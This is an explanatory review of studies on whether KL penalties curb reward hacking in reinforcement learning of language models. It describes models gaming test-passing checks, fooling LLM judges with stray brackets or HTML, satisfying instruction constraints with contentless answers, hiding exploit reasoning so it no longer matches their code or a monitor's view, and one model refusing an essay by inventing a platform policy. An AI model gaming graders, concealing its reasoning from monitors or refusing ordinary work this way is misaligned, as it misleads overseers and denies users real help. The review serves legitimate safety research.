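A delay could matter because a developer might notice the exploit or finish training before it becomes common. But in several long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to hack again. The researchers don't know why. With so few runs, a difference at any one step could partly reflect when such a collapse happened.

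A KL penalty is most likely to work when the model can often solve the task honestly and the exploit earns no more reward than an honest solution. Neither study tested that situation. These models' honest success rate was below 2%, so training had little to reinforce except the exploits. The exploits also had an advantage because they worked on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen found that a planted error spread most under that condition.

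### Exploits that the prompt didn't describe

The June experiment provides little evidence about reach, because a model doesn't have to discover an exploit that its prompt describes. The description also weakens the penalty. The reference policy receives the same prompt, so it is probably more likely to produce the exploits than it would be without the description. Using them therefore adds less to the KL divergence.

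The March study included runs without these descriptions. Golechha and colleagues first fine-tuned models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. They then ran reinforcement learning with prompts that didn't mention the exploits. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models occasionally used the exploits in coding tests without any hint, while the original models never did.

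All of these runs used β = 0, but the researchers still had to encourage exploration by raising the upper clipping limit and sampling more responses per problem. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, did not. When the researchers put descriptions of the exploits back in the prompt, all four models learned to hack. Removing the KL penalty was therefore not enough to make GPT-OSS hack in this environment, most likely because it almost never tried the exploits unless the prompt mentioned them.

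The larger GPT-OSS model did find exploits by itself in a different experiment. For *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained it and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of flawed coding environments. They used no KL penalty and never told the models about the flaws, but they ordered the tasks to encourage exploration. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, though Kimi never found any on one group of tasks.

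GPT-OSS-120b was trained without a KL penalty in both sets of environments but learned the exploits in only one. The difference could come from the flaws, the order of tasks or other training settings. Yudelson and Ivanov didn't train a version with a penalty, so their experiment can't show whether one would have prevented the model from learning the exploits.

Models also differ in how readily they generalize from one exploit to another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models improved on the new exploits only when explicitly asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models improved with or without being asked. An experiment on reach would therefore need several models as well as undisclosed exploits.

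There is some evidence that a KL penalty can limit exploration, though it comes from a task that didn't involve reward hacking. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Most mistakes came from a few "critical tokens", where the model had to process the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. With an ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its starting level.

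Vassoyan and colleagues then weakened the penalty wherever the pretrained model was uncertain, and the model learned much better. The institute's researchers cite this work as evidence that a KL term making up only 1% of the loss can restrict exploration. An exploit could also depend on one or two unusual choices, so a penalty might delay its discovery. But Vassoyan and colleagues used a tiny model and a task with nothing to exploit, so their result is only a reason to test whether a penalty affects reward hacking.

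### Reasoning that stopped matching the code

In the June study, the penalty most clearly affected the models' written reasoning. Without it, the Olmo model usually described the exploit in its reasoning and then used it. With the penalty, the model often reasoned about how to solve the problem but then submitted an exploit.

Golechha and colleagues used a language model as a monitor to flag responses in which the reasoning and the code didn't match. Mismatches were more common with the penalty in all three Olmo seeds. In the Qwen run, they were already common without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it. The researchers suggest that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems may explain its high starting rate. They don't report checking the monitor against human judgments, which would be useful because reasoning can hint at an exploit without naming it.

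Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS wrote two separate passages of reasoning after training and described the exploit in one of them. The researchers think this happened because OpenAI had already trained the model to reason. The evidence for the penalty's effect therefore comes mainly from Olmo and Qwen.

Their explanation begins with the fact that the penalty applies to reasoning tokens as well as code. In effect, each token receives an additional reward of

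−β log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. Reasoning about how to cheat is unusual under the reference, so the penalty discourages it. Reasoning about an algorithm is ordinary and adds little to the KL.

This matters most when the model can use the exploit without first working it out in writing. The tests then pass whichever kind of reasoning comes before the code, so the main reward doesn't favor either kind, and even a small penalty can determine which becomes common. If the exploit is hard enough to require written reasoning, responses that contain this reasoning succeed more often. In that case, Golechha and colleagues expect the reward to outweigh the penalty, so that the reasoning matches the code.

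They connect this to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), which separates rewards for the output from rewards for the reasoning. The two conflict when reasoning that scores well can't describe what the model must do to produce a high-scoring output. The framework predicts that models will then hide their reasoning. In the institute's experiment, the conflict came from the KL penalty, which acted as an implicit reward, rather than from any explicit reward.

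To support this account, the researchers measured how much of the KL came from the reasoning and how much from the code. The reasoning contributed much less when it didn't match the code than it did in a run trained to keep the two consistent. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish the cause, because ordinary problem-solving text would be close to the reference model's output whatever had led the model to write it.

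The ideal penalty described earlier wouldn't necessarily have this effect. Suppose that in one response out of 1,000, the starting model explained an exploit and then used it, and that in one out of 100,000, it used the exploit without explaining it. Both earn the same reward, so the best policy under an exact KL penalty would keep explained exploits 100 times as common as unexplained ones. The penalty would favor unexplained exploits only if they were more common at the start.

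The difference may come from how the institute's code applied the penalty. A KL term in the loss acts on each token separately, so it discourages unusual reasoning but doesn't discourage ordinary reasoning that makes the exploit after it more surprising. If the code used GRPO's usual k3 estimator, the push against a sudden switch to the exploit would also stay below β, however rarely the reference model made that switch. Subtracting the penalty from the reward for the whole response would test this explanation, because the reasoning would then also be penalized for an exploit that didn't follow from it.

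Models trained without a KL penalty can also hack without saying so. Qwen did this in the run at β = 0, and so did Kimi K2.5. Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi K2.5 state that it was going to cheat, although GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" under similar training. Dropping the penalty removes one reason for the mismatch but doesn't guarantee that a model will describe its exploits.

### Changing what the penalty applies to

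To test whether the penalty on reasoning tokens causes the mismatch, Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty only to the final code when training the Olmo model. The rate of mismatches fell by about half, so the penalty on reasoning seems to be part of the cause, but the remaining mismatches need another explanation. A reader who commented on the study similarly noted that a simple comparison of penalties doesn't explain why the reasoning still failed to match.

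Perhaps nothing in this version favored accurate reasoning, since the tests did not check the reasoning and the model could already produce the exploit without it. The reasoning could then drift toward or away from accuracy, as it apparently did in the Qwen run without a penalty.

The researchers also kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the monitor found a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its code. The reasoning then came to match the code. An unexplained exploit still earned 3.5 of the 4 points for passing, so the deduction gave the model an incentive to disclose hacking but little incentive to stop.

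Such a small deduction can work because DAPO compares responses within a group. If every response passes by using an exploit and half of them explain it, the rewards differ only by 0.5. DAPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half the group had passed and half had failed.

The same monitor supplied the deduction and measured the improvement, which makes the result less reassuring, because a model could learn to write whatever passes the monitor. The researchers raise this concern and don't know whether training on the reasoning would make that reasoning less useful for detecting other problems.

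### Misalignment and open reasoning

The researchers tested the models for broader misalignment, such as interfering with a monitoring system or framing a colleague. Models whose reasoning matched their hacking had a significantly higher misalignment rate than models whose reasoning didn't match.

The higher rate appeared both in the model trained without a KL penalty and in the one with the penalty and the deduction for mismatches. Since a penalty alone didn't keep misalignment low, the difference seems related to the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that repeatedly reasons about cheating may absorb the behavior more deeply, while one that skips this reasoning may only memorize the exploit. If so, the training that makes hacking easier to detect could also worsen its wider effects.

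The evidence for this is mixed. In the March study, two small Olmo models had almost the same average misalignment score (4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02), even though mismatched reasoning was much more common with the penalty. Golechha and colleagues also warn that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that doesn't write down its goals, so some of the measured difference could come from the tests.

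Yudelson and Ivanov provide a stronger counterexample: their GPT-OSS model often announced that it was cheating, yet scored close to zero on broader misalignment tests, including those MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Reasoning openly about exploits therefore isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment. The model, the variety of exploits and how it learned about them may matter more.

### Whether it could happen in production

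The institute's researchers are unsure how much their result matters for the training of leading models. The result requires an exploitable environment, an exploit that the model can use without written reasoning, and a KL penalty or some other pressure on the reasoning.

Golechha and colleagues consider the first condition plausible because Anthropic's production environments contained the same flaws. For the second, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several existing sets of exploitable tasks. The models could almost always come up with the exploits without reasoning first. They were asked to do so, however, so the test doesn't show how often they would normally do it. More complicated exploits might still require reasoning that a monitor could read.

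The last condition is the hardest to check, since the leading companies don't publish their KL settings. Other training methods that act on reasoning tokens, such as on-policy distillation, could have a similar effect. The researchers therefore argue that a company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning should also disclose any KL penalty or similar pressure.

They also list reasons for doubt. Their exploits were few, simple and the same on every problem, and leading models may describe their actions more accurately to begin with. Companies may also have filtered out flaws that a model can exploit this easily. The researchers suggest that people with access to production training records look for cases where a model first reasons about an exploit, then stops mentioning it but keeps using it.

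## Answer checkers and LLM judges with the penalty on and off

The UK AI Security Institute graded its models with a program that had known flaws. Ackermann and colleagues instead compared a program that checked the final answer with an LLM judge, using the same mathematics problems. They trained small models under each grader, with and without a KL penalty. The penalty didn't help when the program graded the answers, but it kept one of the two models from collapsing when the LLM judge did.

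### The same problems with two graders

The training data was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training used Dr. GRPO, and β was 0.05 in the runs with a KL penalty.

The program gave up to 2 points for a correct answer. The judge was another Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It received the problem, the correct solution, and the trained model's reasoning and answer, then wrote a one-sentence verdict and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled this score to a maximum of 2 points. The trained model could earn 3 more points for formatting under either grader.

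The table gives accuracy on test problems after training. The last column shows gradient regularization, the researchers' alternative to the KL penalty.

| Grader | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
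| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points. Each 0.5B figure averages three runs that differed by only about a point, so the drop is real, at least at this β. Li and colleagues also found that a penalty could lower accuracy. The half-point difference at 1.5B comes from single runs and is too small to mean much.

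The larger model, trained with the LLM judge and no KL penalty, ended far below its starting accuracy. The penalty prevented this, but the model still finished 17 points below the one trained with the answer-checking program and the same penalty. At 0.5B, the penalty's apparent benefit was smaller than the spread between the runs without it, so the best evidence for the penalty in these experiments is one pair of runs with the larger model.

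The models trained without regularization fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. A KL penalty is better suited to preventing this kind of exploit than most others, because strange text adds to the KL at many tokens.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily such tricks fool different graders. The model that Ackermann and colleagues used as a judge, given a different prompt from theirs, accepted fake answers wrapped in HTML or Markdown only 5.9% of the time, but a weakness doesn't have to be very common for a model to learn to exploit it during training.

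Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. They rejected about 14% of correct answers, but when they accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, it was correct more than 99% of the time. Such rejections waste good responses but don't reward bad ones, which helps explain why dropping the KL penalty did no harm when a rule-based checker supplied the reward.

### Formatting and easy questions

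Ackermann and colleagues also describe two forms of reward hacking under the rule-based reward. On GSM8K, the 0.5B model without regularization concentrated on the formatting points, which lowered its accuracy. With gradient regularization, its formatting was slightly worse but more of its answers were correct.

This is a loose use of "reward hacking", since the model was doing something the researchers had asked for. A perfectly formatted wrong answer earned 3 points, more than the 2 points available for correctness. Reducing the formatting reward might have solved the problem without regularization.

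The other case comes from MATH, a harder set of problems. The researchers trained the 1.5B model for 1,000 steps and grouped test questions by how well the model had done on similar ones before training. Without regularization, accuracy improved on every group during the first 250 steps. After that, it rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four. With gradient regularization, accuracy kept improving on all five groups.

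Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the unregularized model hacked the reward by learning only the easiest questions. But the largest fall was in the second-easiest group, so the pattern could also be ordinary overfitting or instability. They didn't train a model on MATH with a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would have helped.

### Gradient regularization

Instead of limiting drift, gradient regularization discourages the model from settling where a small change to its weights would change the reward a lot. The objective becomes

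E[ r(x, y) ] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the regularization. The norm ‖∇J‖ is the length of the gradient. It is large on the steep side of a narrow peak and small on flat ground.

The argument for this begins with the claim that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a score of 1, but give the same answer with some stray brackets a 5. The brackets don't improve the answer, so the jump in score must be the judge's error.

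If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a large difference in their rewards means the grader is wrong about at least one of them. Penalizing the gradient norm steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Under the theory's assumptions, small changes to the responses then barely affect it either. The model should therefore produce fewer pairs of similar responses with very different rewards, reducing this kind of grading error.

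Ackermann and colleagues put a number on the last step. They measure a grader's error by how badly it predicts which of two responses is better. Sharp differences in reward raise this error by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

Here P is the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in reward by more than K. L is the fastest rate at which true quality can change with distance, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The bound holds when K is larger than Lδ. Sharp differences in reward between nearby responses therefore imply errors, but a flat reward isn't necessarily accurate.

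In practice, the training code computes the gradient twice. After the first calculation, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that makes the model worse, then computes the gradient again on the same responses. The update is

g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients and ε is the size of the move. In the mathematics runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, so g₁ cancels and the model simply follows g₂. On flat ground the two gradients are nearly the same, but near a narrow peak they can differ greatly.

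The extra calculation adds little time. On MATH, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The GSM8K runs with the judge support the idea. Without regularization, the gradient norm rose as the model began to exploit the judge. Gradient regularization gave the best accuracy in every row of the table, and with it a 1.5B judge produced about the same result as a 4B judge without it.

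The comparison with the KL penalty may not be entirely fair. The researchers tuned neither β nor γ for the mathematics runs. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for training without any regularization, but don't report trying both for the KL penalty. The final runs with gradient regularization used the higher rate, and the others used the lower one. A better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

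The theory also makes assumptions that don't describe language models well. It treats responses as points in a continuous space, sampled from a normal distribution, and assumes the reward varies smoothly. Text consists of discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The researchers suggest measuring distance by meaning, but acknowledge that quality might still change abruptly.

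Ackermann and colleagues also warn that gradient regularization could cause reward hacking if a grader gives high rewards across a broad, flat region of wrong responses. The gradient norm would be low there, so monitoring it could give false reassurance. They didn't see this happen, but it could plausibly occur in coding tasks, where a command that makes the tests report success may work whatever code surrounds it. The model could then vary that code without losing reward. Gradient regularization is also subject to Moya and colleagues' proof that no correction can offer guarantees without independent information about correctness.

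### Resets on summarization

Gradient regularization may also explain why resetting the reference policy can help. In summarization experiments with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tried fixed values of β from 0.03 to 0.08. None matched a larger β with a reset every 200 steps. Under the stronger reward model used to measure true quality, the best fixed-β model's summaries scored higher than human-written ones 62.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the model with resets.

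Resets also helped a larger Pythia model and a 0.5B Qwen model, but made almost no difference for a 1.5B Qwen model (82.0% with resets and 82.5% without). In theory, resets weaken the penalty to β/i after i stages. Lowering β on that schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resetting.

The researchers think the improvement comes from the later part of each stage. After a reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient norm jumps. Once the reward levels off, the gradient norm falls, and so does the reward model's error on the policy's responses. The next stage then starts from a region where the reward model is more reliable. This requires each stage to continue training after the reward levels off, and R1-Zero's stages may not have done so.

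### A sweep of β against a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, found no benefit from a KL penalty. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of true quality and had it score responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores and used those models as judges during training. Some judges reasoned before scoring, and others gave a score directly.

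Without a KL penalty, every model trained with a direct-scoring judge eventually hacked it. The judge's scores approached the maximum of 9, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge delayed the hacking and let true quality reach a higher peak, but quality still declined afterward.

To test the KL penalty, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with their largest direct-scoring judge, which has 14 billion parameters. They compared penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking, according to gpt-oss-120b's scores.

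The paper plots the scores over training but doesn't state them for each β. Its text says that models with β above 0.01 could reach high scores from the training judge. A stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so "above" may be a slip for "below". If so, the strongest penalties held down the judge's scores without protecting true quality.

Models trained with reasoning judges also exploited weaknesses in gpt-oss-120b, the standard of true quality, earning high scores from it by refusing ordinary requests. One model, asked for an essay about habits, replied that platform policy prohibited writing essays, then invented such a policy and praised its own refusal. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter run could have missed the exploit. The researchers used no KL penalty by default and don't report testing whether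 one would have prevented the false refusals.

### An older result with learned reward models

The Meta and Yale researchers note that their result agrees with that of Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 varied the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. At any given KL distance from the starting model, a policy trained with a penalty scored higher on that reward model but no better on the "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores.

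Gao and colleagues also questioned whether KL distance is a good measure of how hard a policy has been optimized. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL distance from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance for a similar improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the KL distance without affecting the reward.

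The reset experiments support this doubt. At a similar distance from the starting model, the policies with resets had better true scores than those with a fixed β. The true score at a given distance therefore depends on how training got there, even though Gao and colleagues found that changing β alone made no difference.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Trained model | Grader in training | Measure of true quality | Effect of the KL penalty |
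|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B | Learned reward model | 6B reward model | Similar to early stopping |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.5B judge | Exact answers | Large benefit at 1.5B, unclear at 0.5B |
| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | 0.5B to 3B | Learned reward model | GPT-4.1 nano | Gain of 4 to 9 points |
| *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* | 8B | Fine-tuned 14B judge | gpt-oss-120b | No clear benefit |

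Model size probably isn't the main reason. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that true quality peaked at almost the same KL distance in both, with a similar gap between apparent and true quality. But they trained against learned reward models, and an LLM judge could behave differently.

Training length is a more likely reason. A GSM8K run with gradient regularization and the 1.5B judge took 84 minutes on eight GPUs. The Meta and Yale researchers trained their models for up to 1,200 steps, which took around 120 hours on 32 GPUs, plus more GPUs for the reasoning judges. A penalty that slows an exploit could appear to prevent it in the shorter run, even if the exploit would emerge with longer training.

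Early stopping also affects the comparison. The GSM8K table gives accuracy at the end of training, after the unpenalized models had passed their peak. A developer who checked some answers independently could have stopped earlier. The 1.5B model's accuracy was 37.5% before training and 1.9% at the end.

But early stopping didn't replace the penalty in every experiment. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early and measured how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the model's response to a reference response. It preferred the 3B model's response 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. This conflicts with the idea that the penalty is only another form of early stopping. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since they tried several values of β and reported the best.

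The same β could also have had different effects because the Meta and Yale researchers used GRPO, whose normalization weakens the penalty as scores cluster near 9. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.02 without this normalization. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which avoids this effect.

The choice of judge can matter more than the penalty. Huang and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on mathematics without the penalty (β = 0), using an LLM judge to review answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. With a 1.5B judge they had fine-tuned for the task, the model began to hack after about 450 steps, submitting a single "{" or long strings of gibberish that the judge accepted as correct. Without the fine-tuning, the same judge was less accurate on ordinary answers, but the model didn't exploit it.

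They then tried xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training, again with no KL penalty. Giving a direct verdict can't fully explain this close match, because the direct-scoring judges in the Meta and Yale study all failed. Checking an answer against a known solution is also a much narrower task than rating an essay.

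### Prevention or delay

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's weaknesses a model exploits first. They predicted this from each exploit's "exposure", the expected number of times per training step that the model produces the exploit and the judge accepts it. For example, if the model uses an exploit in 2% of a step's 256 responses and the judge accepts half of them, its exposure is 2.56.

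One study trained a 1.5B Qwen model with seven different judges and no KL penalty. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of those runs. A judge's error rate therefore isn't enough to predict hacking, because the model also has to produce the exploit.

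Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 kinds of exploit in the study, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of the exploits before reinforcement learning. In control runs without these examples, no exploit took hold within 300 steps, or 76,800 responses. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, and their model had produced about 3.7 million by the time it began to hack. The control runs are therefore weak evidence about whether exploits would take hold in a larger run.

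In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold after 234 to 804 responses using it had been rewarded. The time it needed to take hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. Exploits took hold only on hard problems. Few other responses earned a reward on those problems, so GRPO gave each accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy problems.

Lyu and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, but one could only slow an exploit's growth, not change its initial exposure. If the penalty eventually cancels the reward's push toward the exploit, the exploit levels off. Otherwise, it still takes over, but later than it would without the penalty.

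*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a different kind of reward by training a coding model to maximize its own confidence, which caused its accuracy to collapse. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the growth in confidence and delayed the collapse, though the paper reports that it didn't fully prevent the decline. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and was 13.0% at step 80, compared with 9.3% at step 200 without it. The difference in steps makes the benefit hard to measure.

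The long runs in the Meta and Yale study also suggest that the KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking, at least up to β = 0.1. The best potential counterexample is the 1.5B model that Ackermann and colleagues trained with a judge and a KL penalty. They report its accuracy only at the end of a short run, so the penalty could have prevented the model from learning the exploit or just slowed the learning. Continuing that run until the exploit either spread or stopped growing would help show which happened.

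## Olmo 3: exploits measured against the model's starting behaviour

A KL penalty can hold back an exploit only if the reference policy would rarely have produced it. Outsiders can seldom check this, because most developers release only finished models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published intermediate checkpoints as well for Olmo 3, its family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an RLVR recipe with no KL penalty, so anyone can use the checkpoints to compare the models before and after RLVR without that penalty.

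*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that both the instruction-following and the reasoning versions went through DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) immediately before RLVR, so comparing the checkpoints before and after RLVR isolates its effect fairly cleanly. Ai2 also discarded prompts that the model already passed too often to learn from. The model has fewer honest successes on the harder prompts that remain, so exploits can make up a larger share of the responses that earn reward.

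A result from the same model family suggests that training mostly strengthens what a model can already do. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, tracked 30 competition questions while training an Olmo model on mathematics directly from its pretrained base. Most questions that the model failed in all 32 attempts before training remained unsolved afterwards, and most of the improvement came from questions it could already solve sometimes. But 32 attempts can easily miss a response that occurs once in 1,000, and an exploit may be much easier to find by chance than the solution to a competition problem.

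### Responses that pass the check and ignore the request

The Olmo checkpoints show signs of reward hacking in verifiable instruction following, where it is easy to see. This task adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as a banned word or a required number of sentences. A program checks whether the response meets the constraint, but not whether it answers the request.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) compared three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints on a benchmark of this kind, IFBench. In all three pairs, the RLVR model satisfied more constraints than the DPO model, but language models rated its answers worse. Ai2 had also trained the RLVR models on other tasks, so the comparison can't show that the instruction checkers caused the whole decline.

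The researchers therefore trained five other model configurations on instruction following alone, using GRPO with β = 0.001. These were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had finished DPO. On average, the share of constraints they satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while their answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 10.

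In one test, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model defined all four but left out the markers, so it failed the check. The trained model passed by listing the four names with the markers but without definitions.

Another prompt asked what a piece of code did and required an answer that didn't repeat any word more than five times. The starting model gave a good explanation that passed. After training, the model answered only "config", which also passed. Across all prompts that the models passed both before and after training, quality fell by 1.26 points on average, compared with 2.05 points where they had failed before and passed afterward.

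At the theoretical optimum, even a weak KL penalty would probably have preserved the good explanation, but real training can spread an exploit from one prompt to another. A very short answer reliably avoids repeating words or breaking a sentence rule, so a model that learns to give short answers on difficult constraints can start giving them on easy ones, where it used to answer well. The results fit this account. On constraints about words, where the starting models struggled most, pass rates rose the most, quality fell the most and answers became much shorter.

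### How unusual the exploits were

Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured how natural each response would have been for the starting model if the user had made only the request. For a request x and a response y of |y| tokens, the measure is

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is one token, y_<t is the text before it, and π_ref is the model before RLVR. For Olmo 3, π_ref is the DPO checkpoint. The average fell in all three Olmo pairs, though the paper shows the amounts only in a graph. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model without written reasoning, it fell from −1.50 to −5.91. In terms of the geometric mean, the starting model gave each token a probability of about 22% before training and about 0.3% afterward.

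This doesn't establish that the starting model couldn't have produced the exploits, because the measure leaves the constraint out of the prompt. An otherwise bizarre list full of "!?!?" is quite ordinary when the prompt asks for it. A KL penalty is computed with the full prompt, including the constraint, and the paper doesn't report how likely the starting model was to give these responses to that prompt.

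Averaging over tokens can also make a short response look rarer than it is. If a reply has two tokens, including the one that ends it, and an average log-probability of −5.9 per token, its total log-probability is −11.8. The model would therefore write it about once in 133,000 tries. The Qwen run generated about 3 million responses, enough to produce this reply more than 20 times if it were equally likely on every prompt. A good 485-token answer with an average of −1.5 has a far lower total probability because there are many other ways to write a good answer.

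One example suggests that training strengthened a behaviour the starting model already had. A user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The trained Qwen model gave one sentence of explanation and then wrote, "Every sentence ends with an emoji." The starting model had ended its answer with the same odd sentence, but after a much longer explanation.

### What a stronger penalty did

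Nobody has published a version of Olmo 3 trained with a KL penalty. But *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* varies the KL coefficient β from 0 to 0.05 on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Stronger penalties reduced the damage to answer quality. At β = 0.05, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but the share of constraints satisfied had risen only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 41.4% at β = 0.001.

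In this case, a KL penalty did prevent reward hacking under a program that checks answers, but it also prevented nearly all the learning that would have happened without it. In theory, the model could learn much more under the same penalty. If the starting model satisfies a constraint 22% of the time, a policy that kept only its passing responses, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.22), or about 1.5 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.076, while the reward would rise by 0.78. The model evidently couldn't select its passing responses so precisely. It had to change how it wrote in general, and the penalty discouraged that change whether or not the resulting answer was good.

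The researchers' alternative, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), builds the comparison with the starting model into the reward. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without the constraint. Both responses are scored with ℓ, which leaves out the constraint. The first response's score is usually the lower limit and the second's the upper limit. The reward for a new response depends on where its score falls relative to these limits.

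| Score of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Fraction of constraints satisfied |
| Between the limits | The same fraction, plus 0.1 if it is above zero |
| Above the upper limit | 0 |

A response like "config" can still earn the ordinary reward, but one that satisfies the constraint and reads like an answer to the request earns slightly more. GRPO can turn this small difference into a large one, as it can with the UK AI Security Institute's deduction for mismatched reasoning.

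Across the five configurations, CALIF raised the share of constraints satisfied to 34.6% and left quality at 4.6, about where it started. The gain in constraints satisfied was less than half of the gain from ordinary training, though much of the ordinary gain came from responses with little content. The researchers didn't try CALIF on Olmo. A language model rated quality, so a person might judge some answers differently.

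Results on three other benchmarks with more detailed grading support the main result. On one of them, ordinary training raised the Tülu model's score for format and length from 51.4% to 55.4% but lowered its score for usefulness and factual accuracy from 58.9% to 50.0%. With CALIF, the scores were 55.1% and 58.6%.

### Exploits that look ordinary

CALIF needs its upper limit because a response can be an exploit without being unusual. In one experiment, the researchers gave a larger bonus the more likely a response was under the starting model. The Qwen model learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their likelihood score rose from −1.50 to −0.68, well above that of its normal answers. Quality fell to 1.91, lower than with no bonus. A model that has begun to repeat itself can continue while adding little KL, like the silent teacher in the experiment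 by Cohen and colleagues, so a limit on drift would do little to stop it.

Some exploits are an easier version of the task. Moya and colleagues describe an example from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. For instance, if 4 and 10 are labeled "yes" and 7 is labeled "no", the rule might be "even numbers". Models trained with RLVR often listed the label of each example instead of giving a rule. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the response gave the right labels. A starting model would probably produce such a list now and then before RLVR, because labels copied from the prompt are ordinary text.

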